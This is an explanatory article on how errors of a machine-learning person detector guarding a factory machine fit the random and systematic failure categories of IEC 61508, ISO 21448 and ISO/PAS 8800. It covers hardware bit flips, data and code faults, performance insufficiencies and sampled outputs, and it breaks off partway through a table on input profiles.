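# Machine-learning errors in functional safety: random failure, systematic failure or neither

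## Random failures, systematic failures and safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for equipment that must act to keep people from harm, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high or a brake that stops a press when someone reaches into it. It covers active systems made of sensors, electronics and actuators, but not passive protection such as fences and firewalls. The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Process plants, machinery, cars and railways have their own standards, most of them descended from it.

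Engineers who follow functional safety standards calculate how often hardware will fail and limit design mistakes through a rigorous development process. Machine learning fits neither treatment well. An ordinary program follows rules that an engineer wrote, while a trained model's behaviour comes from fitting many numerical parameters to example data. The model's errors stem from how its developers built it, as design mistakes do, yet testers can measure how often they occur, as they can for parts that wear out. Anyone approving such a model for a safety job must therefore decide which treatment its errors should get, and the answer depends a good deal on the exact wording of the standards.

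### Safety functions, demands and dangerous failures

A safety function is a single task, such as "close the inlet valve when the pressure exceeds 10 bar". A demand is an event that requires the function to act, here a rise in pressure above 10 bar. A dangerous failure prevents the function from acting when a demand occurs. A safe failure triggers the action when there is no demand, which in this example closes the valve and interrupts production.

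Whether a defect is dangerous depends on the component's safety function. For example, a valve that will not close is dangerous if safety requires it to close, but harmless if safety requires it to open (Lundteigen, 2026, *Reliability and safety analysis*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology).

Most safety equipment also sits idle for long stretches. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a dangerous failure can therefore stay hidden until a demand arrives, which is why operators test the equipment at intervals.

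### Two kinds of failure

Part 4 of the standard, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), contains the definitions. Ladkin (2018) reproduces the two relevant ones, with their notes, in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists.

A *random hardware failure* occurs at a random time and results from one or more mechanisms of physical degradation in the hardware. In a standard example, a relay's contacts pit a little each time they switch and eventually weld together, so the relay can no longer break the circuit. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but an engineer with a thousand of them in service can forecast fairly well how many will fail in a year. According to the note to the definition, equipment with many components fails at predictable rates but at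 unpredictable times.

A *systematic failure* is deterministically related to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors will remove it. Suppose a programmer types 12 bar as the shutdown threshold for a vessel that needs protection at 10. The function will then fail at 11 bar every time, in every copy of the controller, and replacing the controller with a new one of the same type won't help. A tester can also produce the failure at will by raising the pressure to 11 bar, which the notes also list as a mark of systematic failure. A related ISO technical report, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, describes the contrast with random failure in terms of probability, stating that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once the right conditions hold.

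The word "random" can mislead readers who come from statistics. Ladkin explains the IEC's usage as "It means that your kit breaks." He also points to the last note, which classes every failure of a safety-related system as either random hardware or systematic. The IEC defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic cause and a remedy in redesign, but in practice the term also covers any failure that is not a hardware breakdown. A wrong threshold is systematic in both senses. The IEC's vocabulary does not settle the matter either. One Electropedia entry, *systematic failure* (2014), copies the IEC 61508 wording, but Ladkin reports that another part of the same vocabulary, written by a different committee, has a definition that conflicts with it.

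Random and systematic failures are also hard to separate in field data. Lundteigen argues that systematic faults are probably the largest contributor to failure rates in plants. Manufacturers leave these faults out of their published rates because they cannot foresee how customers will install and use a device. The published rates are so low that wear alone can hardly explain the failures maintenance crews find. Crews often lack the time to trace a root cause, so they repair the unit, the fault recurs, and it looks random in the statistics. This practitioner's argument comes without a dataset, but it suggests that the split between the two categories depends partly on how failures are counted.

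### The four safety integrity levels

To work out how dependable a safety function must be, a team first assesses the risk of the unprotected equipment and decides how much the function must reduce that risk. It then assigns the function a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1, the least demanding, to 4. Each level sets a numerical limit on dangerous failure, and the measure used depends on how often the function has to act.

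Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional safety*, draws the line at one demand a year. Below it the function works in low-demand mode, and the measure is the average probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand occurs, PFDavg. At one demand a year or more it works in high-demand mode, or in continuous mode if it forms part of normal operation, and the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, PFH. (The letters once stood for a "probability" per hour. The IEC dropped the phrase and kept the abbreviation.)

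| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

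The third column, which appears in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), is the reciprocal of PFDavg. In Lundteigen's example, a function with a PFDavg of 0.005 may fail on one demand in 200. If a demand comes once a year, the hazardous event the function guards against will happen about once in 200 years, so the function cuts the event's frequency by a factor of 200.

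*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software statistics, explains that the table's lower bounds limit what anyone may claim and do not require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. The IEC set them at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system because it judged that relatively complex systems cannot at present do better. The chapter also reasonably objects to the word "frequency", since a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in about 11,400 years of operation, and few systems accumulate enough hours for anyone to observe it.

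### The calculation for hardware

Take a single relay, one channel with no backup, whose dangerous failures stay hidden until someone tests it. Let λ be the rate of those failures per hour, and let T be the number of hours between proof tests, which are tests that expose any hidden failure so that technicians can repair it. If λ is constant, the probability that the relay has already failed at time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is small this is very nearly λt. The probability therefore climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, drops back, and starts again. The average height of that saw-tooth is half its peak:

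PFDavg ≈ λT / 2

With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (one hidden dangerous failure in about 228 years of service) and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), the result is about 0.0022, which is within the SIL 2 band. If the operator tests the same relay only every five years, the result rises to about 0.011, which is in the SIL 1 band.

The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, with no batch of early failures and no wear-out at the end of life. The test must also find every hidden failure, and repair must be quick. Units must fail independently, partly because engineers estimate λ by pooling many units, but mainly because the benefit of redundancy depends on independence. If two of these relays are wired in series, so that either can break the circuit, the function is lost only when both have failed. With full independence, the average becomes (λT)²/3, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 340 times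 lower than for one relay.

Real pairs do much worse, because one cause can disable both units. Lundteigen's illustration is a pair of shutdown valves that both fail to close because both have the same undersized actuator. Analysts allow for this with a factor β, the share of the failure rate that comes from shared causes. At β = 5 per cent the pair of relays comes out at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, only 19 times better than one, and nearly all of what remains is the shared part. (An undersized actuator is a design mistake, so something very like a systematic fault has entered a calculation meant for random ones.)

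The arithmetic is simpler in high-demand mode, where demands arrive too often for a yearly test to help and the PFH of a single channel is roughly λ. Engineers add the values along the chain from sensor to actuator, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* instructs, and the sum must stay under the limit for the whole function. Two parts at 5 × 10⁻⁷ each would already reach the SIL 2 limit.

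Even for hardware, a low average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is not enough. The standard also has rules on architecture, which depend on how well engineers understand a device and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are either safe or caught by diagnostics. Devices with processors are usually type B, the less well understood class. By the main route that Lundteigen describes, a single type B device with a safe failure fraction of 75 per cent can support SIL 1 at most, however low its PFDavg.

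### Why software gets a grade and no rate

Programs do not wear out, and the IEC recognises only two categories of failure, so every software failure is systematic and is left out of the calculation. The notes to the definitions explain that the events leading to a systematic failure are hard to predict, so nobody can give an accurate statistical figure for its rate. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the certification consultancy exida, gives another reason from the committee's discussions. Members thought of a systematic failure as the direct result of a design or procedural problem that could be fixed permanently. There is little point in forecasting the rate of failures from a fault that will be removed.

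Safety engineers had these concerns while the standard was being developed. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays in the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted them because a software fault could stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered it.

The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a developer to claim that a safety function has achieved its target failure measure, provided that the work has met all the requirements of the standard. The IEC's draft of the third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps this passage almost word for word.

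The requirements become stricter at higher SILs. Each element of a safety function, such as a controller or a software library, receives a *systematic capability* from 1 to 4, which rates the confidence that its developers have controlled systematic faults well enough for the corresponding SIL. Developers earn this rating largely by following tables that list techniques in rows and SILs in columns. Each cell contains a code for mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation, or not recommended. A developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission in writing.

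In Lundteigen's adapted extracts, a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many careless mistakes, is highly recommended at all four levels. Using static analysis to check the error-prone parts of the language systematically has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3. In a table for hardware design, formal mathematical specification has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is one of several recommended options from SIL 2 upwards, with the expected effectiveness rising from low to high. Independent assessors then check samples of the work.

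Engineers accept by convention that using techniques listed in a table, such as a strongly typed language and static analysis, corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Although the scheme has a long record of use, no measurement connects the techniques to that rate. The IEC describes the requirements as resting on "experience and judgement" from industry, and according to Lundteigen, their stated aim is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL target.

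The SIL target applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to actuator, and a failure counts against it whatever the cause. However, the calculation covers only random hardware failures, while the conditions for claiming the target address systematic ones. If the calculation gives a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a SIL 2 function, hardware failures use a fifth of the 10⁻⁶ allowance, but nobody has calculated how much systematic failures use.

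Whether statistics apply to software failures is disputed. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* grants that a program which fails on a given input will fail on it every time. But the process that delivers the inputs may be random, in which case the failures also occur at random and their rate can be studied. This argument is sound within its scope and consistent with the IEC's definition, since a failure with a deterministic cause can still occur at times that follow a probability law.

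The same chapter identifies a gap in the low-demand measure, PFDavg. Formally, PFDavg is an average unavailability, the proportion of time in which the function could not respond. A program that answers every demand promptly but sometimes wrongly is always available, so on a strict reading its PFDavg is zero however often it errs. That reading is probably too strict, because a note to the IEC's definition also counts failures caused by the demand itself. PFH avoids this gap because it is a frequency of dangerous failures, and it equals the failure rate when that rate is constant on average.

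### Harm without any fault

Random and systematic failures both involve something wrong with the equipment, either a broken part or a design mistake. Driver assistance systems can be unsafe without either. For example, a camera-based braking system can have sound hardware and software that matches its specification, and still fail to brake because low sun has washed out the image of a pedestrian. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In the standard, a *performance insufficiency* is a limit of the intended function that can cause harm although nothing is broken. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns the limit into hazardous behaviour, here the low sun. Developers look for both, reduce them where they can, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

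### A camera that stops a machine

In the example used below, a camera overlooks a factory machine's danger zone, the floor area that its moving parts can reach. A neural network, a common type of trained model, outputs whether each image shows a person. When the output is "person", a relay cuts the power and the machine stops. The developers trained the network once and then froze it, so its parameters do not change in service and an identical image always produces an identical output. The network is the *learned component*, the part of the system whose behaviour was set by training.

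People enter the zone twice an hour on average. If the machine runs round the clock, that makes about 17,500 demands a year, so the function is well inside high-demand mode. The risk assessment assigned it SIL 2, so the PFH of the whole chain from the lens to the brake must stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Much of this system can fail in familiar ways. The image sensor can stop working or the relay can weld shut, which are random hardware failures, and the engineer adds up their rates. The camera has a processor, so it is likely to count as type B, and as a single channel it can then support SIL 2 only if at least 90 per cent of its hardware failures are safe or detected. The ordinary code around the network can fail systematically. For example, a programmer may have made the machine stop after twenty consecutive "person" outputs when the specification called for two. A reviewer can find and correct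 that line, and the code needs a systematic capability of 2.

Suppose a technician in grey overalls crouches beside a grey cabinet inside the zone, and the network outputs "no person", so the machine keeps running. This is a *dangerous error*, a wrong output of the learned component that can lead to harm. The sensor and the relay are working properly, and the processor has executed every instruction correctly. If the technician crouches there again in the same light, the network will very probably make the same error, and a reviewer will find no line of code to correct.

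## Sorting the errors of a machine-learning function

The camera might miss people other than the technician in grey overalls, and for different reasons. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in the network's memory, a programmer could swap red and blue in the network's input images, or annotators could have labelled everyone lying on the floor as background. In each case the machine keeps running with somebody in the danger zone, but the engineer has to tell the causes apart. A hardware failure adds to the PFH sum, while a programming mistake calls for a correction and a check of how it got past review. Safety engineers disagree about what to do when a miss involves no mistake at all.

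### Faults in the processor and its memory

A neural network computes its output through many multiplications and additions. Some of the numbers are *weights*, parameters set during training that stay in memory while the camera runs. Others are *activations*, intermediate results that the processor recomputes for each image. Radiation or an unstable supply voltage can flip a bit in either, and ageing circuits can cause arithmetic errors. Engineers call such errors silent data corruption when they go undetected.

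These are random hardware failures. (Strictly speaking a cosmic ray degrades nothing, since the memory cell works normally after the next write, but engineers count such "soft errors" with the random failures all the same.)

The damage depends heavily on which bit changes. Many networks store each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction, which sets the value within that scale. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

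Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on Tiny YOLO, a small network that finds objects in pictures. They held single bits of the weights permanently at 0 or 1, about 9,000 faults in each layer, and compared the outputs with those of the intact network. Every unsafe result came from an exponent bit. In one picture, the intact network found four objects and the faulty one found only two, which in the danger zone could mean a missed person. The team used only seven pictures for this network, so its percentages are weak evidence, but the exponent result follows from the number format and probably holds widely. They also warn that any change to the weights can alter the outcome, so the camera's engineer would have to repeat the experiment after each retraining.

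A corrupted weight also lasts longer than a corrupted activation. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that the corrupted weight is the same for every input, while a fault in an activation depends on the image that the network is processing. A flipped weight therefore slightly changes the camera's network until somebody reloads the weights, whereas a flipped activation affects only one image.

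Both experiments make the convenient assumption that one bit changes at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) casts doubt on this. It reports the results of more than three million simulator hours spent injecting faults into the logic gates of a GPU, the type of parallel processor that runs most neural networks. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the resulting errors, and the errors followed patterns rather than occurring independently.

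Memory with error-correcting codes (ECC) stores extra check bits, which typically let it repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *SAVE* that many off-the-shelf GPUs lack ECC. In their tests, a single flip could cut a model's accuracy by up to 99 per cent. Their software copies the weights back to the main processor while the network runs and compares them with a clean copy. The camera could perform this check too.

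Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped pairs of bits, which ordinary ECC cannot repair, in the weights of a commercial driver-assistance network and tested it in a driving simulator. With two random bits flipped, the car broke its safe following distance in 0.5 per cent of drives, compared with none without faults. When the researchers searched for the most damaging bits and flipped them at the worst moment, the figure rose to 42 per cent. The higher figure belongs in a security analysis, because chance faults are not aimed at the most damaging bits or moments. But 0.5 per cent may be too low for chance faults, because the random trials flipped only sign bits, which Ruospo and colleagues found harmless.

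The engineer turns a result like this into a failure rate by multiplying it by the rate of bit flips. If the camera's memory suffers one uncorrected flip in 100,000 hours, and one flip in 200 makes the network miss people, the failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The engineer adds this to the rates of the sensor and the relay in the PFH sum, where it takes up a twentieth of the SIL 2 limit.

Field data on the first factor are scarce, but *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some from the technology company ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training language models, the paper's detector found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is half the SIL 2 limit for the camera's entire chain. The comparison is rough. The rate may be too high for the camera, because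 most wrong sums would not turn "person" into "no person", and data-centre chips under constant load may age faster than a camera's processor. It may also be too low, because the detector watched only selected computations, although other checks found only one incident that it had missed.

A fleet average also hides how unevenly errors are distributed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking for machine-learning chips already known to be defective. That is about one every 45 days per chip, far more than radiation causes. A camera with a defective chip will err in this way repeatedly, while cameras with sound chips almost never will.

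A hardware fault can stop a machine-learning processor or leave it running but giving wrong answers. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) separates these two outcomes in tests of a small processor in a proton beam, because counting both as "failure" hides which monitor would have caught the problem. If the camera's relay needs a fresh signal every tenth of a second to keep the power on, a frozen processor stops the machine, which is safe, but a processor that wrongly keeps sending "no person" leaves the machine running.

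### Mistakes in the code, the data and the training specification

Preprocessing is the ordinary code that prepares each image for the network, for example by shrinking it and putting the colour channels in the right order. If the camera delivers blue first but the network was trained with red first, every orange safety vest reaches the network as blue. This is the most familiar type of systematic fault, and a programmer can fix it permanently by changing a line of code.

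Faults in the training data are also systematic, though harder to trace. Suppose annotators are told to mark every person, but one contractor skips people lying down because its software draws only upright boxes. The network then learns to classify a person lying on the floor as part of the floor. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a paper from the German occupational safety institute IFA, states that if the training data contain errors or do not cover the full variety of cases, the model will be equally faulty. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, has a section on avoiding systematic errors due to data.

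The IFA's sentence groups wrong labels with incomplete coverage, but an assessor should keep them apart. A wrong label is someone's mistake and can be corrected. Incomplete coverage is partly unavoidable, since no training set contains every posture in every light. Even with wrong labels, the cause of a miss cannot always be established. If a contractor mislabelled a thousand people on the floor, the cause is clear, but if one label in 100,000 is wrong, nobody could show that it caused a particular miss.

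The specification can be at fault too. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists what the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which features make something a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be when the system must still detect one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. The camera's requirement to "detect a person" has the same gaps, and does not settle whether an arm reaching past the edge of the zone counts.

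If the requirement names crouching people and the team forgot to collect pictures of them, the team broke a written requirement and the fault is systematic. If nobody thought of crouching, the requirement is incomplete. IEC 61508 also treats a mistake in the safety requirements as a cause of systematic failure, so both cases are systematic under that standard. The car industry's standard on intended functionality treats them separately.

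### A sound model that still misses people

Now suppose that the requirement names crouching people, the labels are right and the code does what it should. The network finds 998 of every 1,000 people in the test pictures, and the technician beside the cabinet resembles the two it misses. No reviewer can point to a mistake. Under ISO 21448, ISO (2022) would call this a performance insufficiency. (The standard applies to road vehicles, so for a factory machine it supplies concepts and no rules.)

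ISO's umbrella term *functional insufficiency* covers two kinds of problem. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a cruise control's incomplete specification of the following distance lets the car get too close to the vehicle in front. In a *performance insufficiency*, the specification may be sound but the equipment isn't good enough, as when an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard. The triggering condition in that case is whatever circumstance on the road caused the mistake. A foreseeable action by a user, such as switching on a motorway function in a town, can also be a triggering condition.

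In the camera example, the chain starts with the network's poor recognition of low-contrast shapes. Grey clothes against a grey cabinet trigger this weakness, and the network outputs "no person". ISO calls this an *output insufficiency* because it arises in one element of the system. If nothing later in the chain compensates for it, the hazardous behaviour follows: the machine keeps running. Harm occurs only if the technician is also within reach of a moving part and cannot get clear in time.

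Burton's causal model is much the same: an input uncovers an insufficiency in the trained model, which leads to an erroneous output. He counts this as a safety-related failure only if the processing after the network does not sufficiently compensate. This condition matters because, at 30 images a second, missing a technician in one image delays the stop by a fraction of a second, whereas a technician who stays crouched may go undetected in every image for minutes. Burton leaves software and hardware faults in the platform that runs the model to the existing functional safety standards.

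The word "fault" can mislead here. The faults in *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) were degraded input images, and the hardware was left unaltered. Two object detectors running on a small Nvidia computer kept 89 to 92 per cent of their detections on average and about 70 per cent in the worst case. Those figures describe how the models respond to triggering conditions, so it would be a mistake to enter them as hardware data.

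ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The areas are shown here with examples from the camera.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person walks upright through the zone in a bright vest, and tests show that the network detects them | The technician crouches in grey beside the grey cabinet, and a tester has recorded the miss |
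| **Unknown** | A visitor wears a long raincoat that nobody tested, and the network would detect it | A worker carries a sheet of polished steel that hides most of the body, and nobody has thought of it |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, for example by painting the cabinet yellow. The unknown ones are harder to reduce because developers must first find them, so they run long trials up to a validation target, such as a number of hours without a hazardous event. Retraining complicates this process, because a new model trained to detect the technician may miss somebody the old one detected.

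In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because the measures against them differ. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, while ISO 21448 covers whether the intended function is good enough. Whether this is a difference in kind or a division of labour between committees is disputed.

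### Models that draw their output at random

The camera's network gives the same output whenever it gets the same image. A language model can generate different text from the same input, because at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the surrounding software usually draws one at random in those proportions. Some language models also accept images, so an engineer could ask one whether an image shows a person.

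Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 and "no" 0.03 for a picture of the technician. The software will then answer "no" on about three draws in a hundred, even though nothing has broken or changed. The designer can adjust this rate by setting the *temperature* T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the chance of "no" falls to about 0.1 per cent, and at T = 2 it rises to 15 per cent. In the limit as T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely answer, here "yes".

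The model still makes errors when the randomness is removed. If it gives "yes" a probability of only 0.4 for some other picture, software that always takes the most likely answer will miss that person every time, while software that samples will catch them on about four draws in ten. A deterministic model has an *error region*, the fixed set of inputs on which it is wrong, whereas under sampling each input has its own probability of error.

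Of all the errors the camera could make, these misses look the most random, but they are not random hardware failures because no part has degraded. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes its sequence from a starting number called the seed. An engineer who logged the seed can usually reproduce the miss. The designers chose to sample and could choose not to, so the randomness itself fits the IEC's definition of systematic failure more closely. It is an unusual systematic failure, though, because the software can give the probability of a wrong answer for a given image.

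Parallel processors add a much smaller variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the processor adds the 1 before subtracting, and to 1 if it adds the 1 last. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, which may finish in a different order on each run. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, observed such differences on healthy GPUs while training language models. When they fixed the order of operations, the results matched bit for bit, and training steps took less than 0.01 per cent longer. For the camera, this variation would matter only if the network's score were almost exactly at the threshold between "person" and "no person". A small camera chip may not offer the same settings for fixing the order.

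### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the errors

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. According to the scope reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, it covers undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. The trained model counts as an AI element.

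According to its introduction, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system, which include hardware errors and ordinary systematic errors. It extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, with a causal model of where they come from. A car maker with the camera's problem would therefore classify the flipped bit as a random hardware error, the swapped colours as a systematic error and the overlooked technician as an output insufficiency.

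This scope does not list sampling separately. A "no" produced by random sampling would presumably count as an output insufficiency, because the software did what its designers intended and the result was still wrong.

### Four questions about a missed person

These categories sort errors by cause, but an incident log contains only the effect, so the investigator has to work backwards. Four questions help with this, and answering them requires a record of the raw image, the model version, the camera's serial number and, for a model that samples, the random seed.

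*Does the error repeat on the same input?* The investigator runs the stored image through the same camera again. An error caused by a bit flip in an activation will almost certainly not recur. An error caused by swapped colours or a performance insufficiency will recur, and one caused by a bit flip in a weight will recur until someone reloads the weights. It is therefore worth comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy before restarting the camera, because a restart destroys the evidence.

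One test is to run the same image, software and weights on a second camera of the same type. If the miss disappears, the first camera probably has a hardware fault. If the miss remains, the likely cause is the design.

*Does the error break a written requirement?* An error caused by swapped colours does. A single miss by a sound network usually does not, because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image. Burton proposes requirements that limit how often and how badly the model may deviate, but one miss does not show that the model has exceeded a limit on the rate. If no requirement covers the case, the specification is insufficient.

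*Does retraining move the error?* If retrained with more pictures of people in grey, the network will probably detect the technician but may begin to miss someone else. Retraining does not repair a broken chip or a wrong line of code, although a network trained on images whose colours a bug has swapped may learn to compensate, which hides the bug.

| Cause of the miss | Repeats on the same image? | New hardware cures it? | Breaks a written requirement? | Retraining moves it? |
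|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped activation | Almost never | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Flipped weight | Until someone reloads the weights | Yes, and so does reloading | Yes | No |
| Bug in preprocessing | Yes | No | Yes | Not reliably |
| Wrong labels | Yes | No | Yes, the labelling rules | Yes, with corrected labels |
| Performance insufficiency | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes, often to other images |
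| Sampling | On some draws | No | Depends on the permitted rate | Changes the probability |

Replaying an image only a few times can make a faulty camera look sound. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and it went wrong once. If a fault affects one replay in 50, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 replays will all be clean, and 149 replays are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Zheng and colleagues found faulty GPUs whose error rate on replay ranged from 100 per cent down to 10⁻⁶ per cent, or one in a hundred million. A camera running at 30 images a second would need nearly four months of replays to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the rarest of these errors.

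### A worn chip that errs only on certain numbers

The 23 faulty ByteDance GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied also show that a case can satisfy parts of two definitions. A quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service, another quarter in the first two months, a tenth within six months and 40 per cent at around one year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that electrical stress had slowly changed the resistance of the circuits. The IEC classes physical wear that starts at an unpredictable time as a random hardware failure.

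Yet the errors followed patterns. One GPU gave wrong results only when the numbers it multiplied lay within certain bands, and some faults recurred on every replay. Suppose the camera's processor ages in this way, and grey-on-grey images produce numbers in the bad band. The investigator reruns the stored image and gets the same miss, while other images come out right. This looks like a performance insufficiency, and an investigator who stops there will retrain the network. Retraining may shift the numbers out of the band and so seem to solve the problem. The investigator can find the hardware fault only by running the same image on a second camera.

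The boundary with systematic failure is also unclear. The title *10x Test Escapes* refers to defective chips that slip past the manufacturer's tests. If a manufacturing defect causes the errors, changing the manufacturing process could remove the defect, and the failure would then be systematic under the IEC's wording. Zheng and colleagues attribute their cases to cumulative wear, but the quarter that failed before entering service may have had manufacturing defects.

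For the camera, it is sensible to count such a chip as a random hardware failure, since replacing it cures the fault and nobody can predict when the next one will fail. However, the usual calculations fit it poorly. The errors tend to become more frequent as a chip deteriorates, so a constant failure rate is doubtful. The ECC counters and temperature readings of the faulty GPUs gave no warning, so the engineer cannot count these failures as detected in the safe failure fraction. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report that one widely used diagnostic finds about 70 per cent. A yearly test in which someone walks through the danger zone would probably do worse than either, because one person in one set of clothes presents the chip with few of its possible inputs. A better test would be to replay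 a large, varied set of stored images and compare every output with a healthy camera's, provided the cameras are first set to add numbers in a fixed order.

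## Whether the leftover errors are systematic or random

Suppose the network still overlooks the technician in grey overalls after the engineer has ruled out ageing chips, swapped colours and wrong labels. The engineer must then decide whether to count the miss in the PFH sum with the random hardware failures or treat it as systematic. Safety engineers have argued for both answers, and some have proposed a new category or a mixture. The question is hard partly because "failure" can mean a defect inside the camera or an event on the factory floor, and the two behave differently.

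### A fixed fault that people meet at random

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, argue that probabilities can describe the failures of ordinary software even though those failures are called systematic. "Systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault shows itself, but the failures that users see also depend on which inputs occur. They conclude that systematic failures are "just as 'random' as (conventionally defined) random failures", although the uncertainty comes from a different source.

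Their model carries over to the camera. Let x stand for one demand on the system. A demand includes the way a situation unfolds over time, so here x is a complete entry into the danger zone, from the first step in to the last step out, with all the images in between. Q(x) is the probability that the next entry is x, and the whole distribution Q is the *input profile*. The function w(x) equals 1 if x lies in the error region, so that the machine keeps running, and 0 if the camera stops the machine in time. The probability of a dangerous error at the next entry is then

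p = Σₓ Q(x) w(x)

which is the total probability of all the entries that the camera would miss. Training fixes w, and the factory supplies Q.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, also from City University in London, contains the same model in nearly this notation, with the remark that Q may vary from one user's environment to another. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the model to a trained network that detects no-entry signs in front of a taxiing aircraft. Pai observes that a frozen network is deterministic, so its answer to a given image is systematically right or systematically wrong. He defines its probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong answers when images are drawn from their distribution. The two statements are compatible, and Pai treats them as such.

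The formula also covers a model that draws its output at random. Then w(x) is the probability that the model errs on x, rather than 0 or 1, and the rest of the sum is unchanged.

Nobody can calculate p for a real camera from the sum, because that would require a list of every entry the camera would miss. Littlewood and colleagues concede the same about ordinary programs. Testers instead count the misses in a sample of entries, which gives an estimate of p for the profile that produced the sample.

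The camera's misses can also come in bursts, even though they occur at random. Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to treat the demands on a reactor's shutdown system as independent, because they are likely to come months apart. But people enter the camera's danger zone twice an hour, and they are often the same people. If a technician crouches beside the grey cabinet ten times in one shift, the camera may miss the technician every time and then work perfectly for weeks.

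### The wet season

Suppose the team tested the camera in a dry summer. When the rain begins in autumn, workers crossing the yard put on grey rain capes, so many more of them look like the technician beside the cabinet. The table shows a simplified case in which the camera misses everyone in grey beside the cabinet and nobody else.

| Kind of entry | w | Share of entries during testing | Share of entries in the wet season |
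|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking upright in the open | 0 | 0.9500 | 0.9451 |
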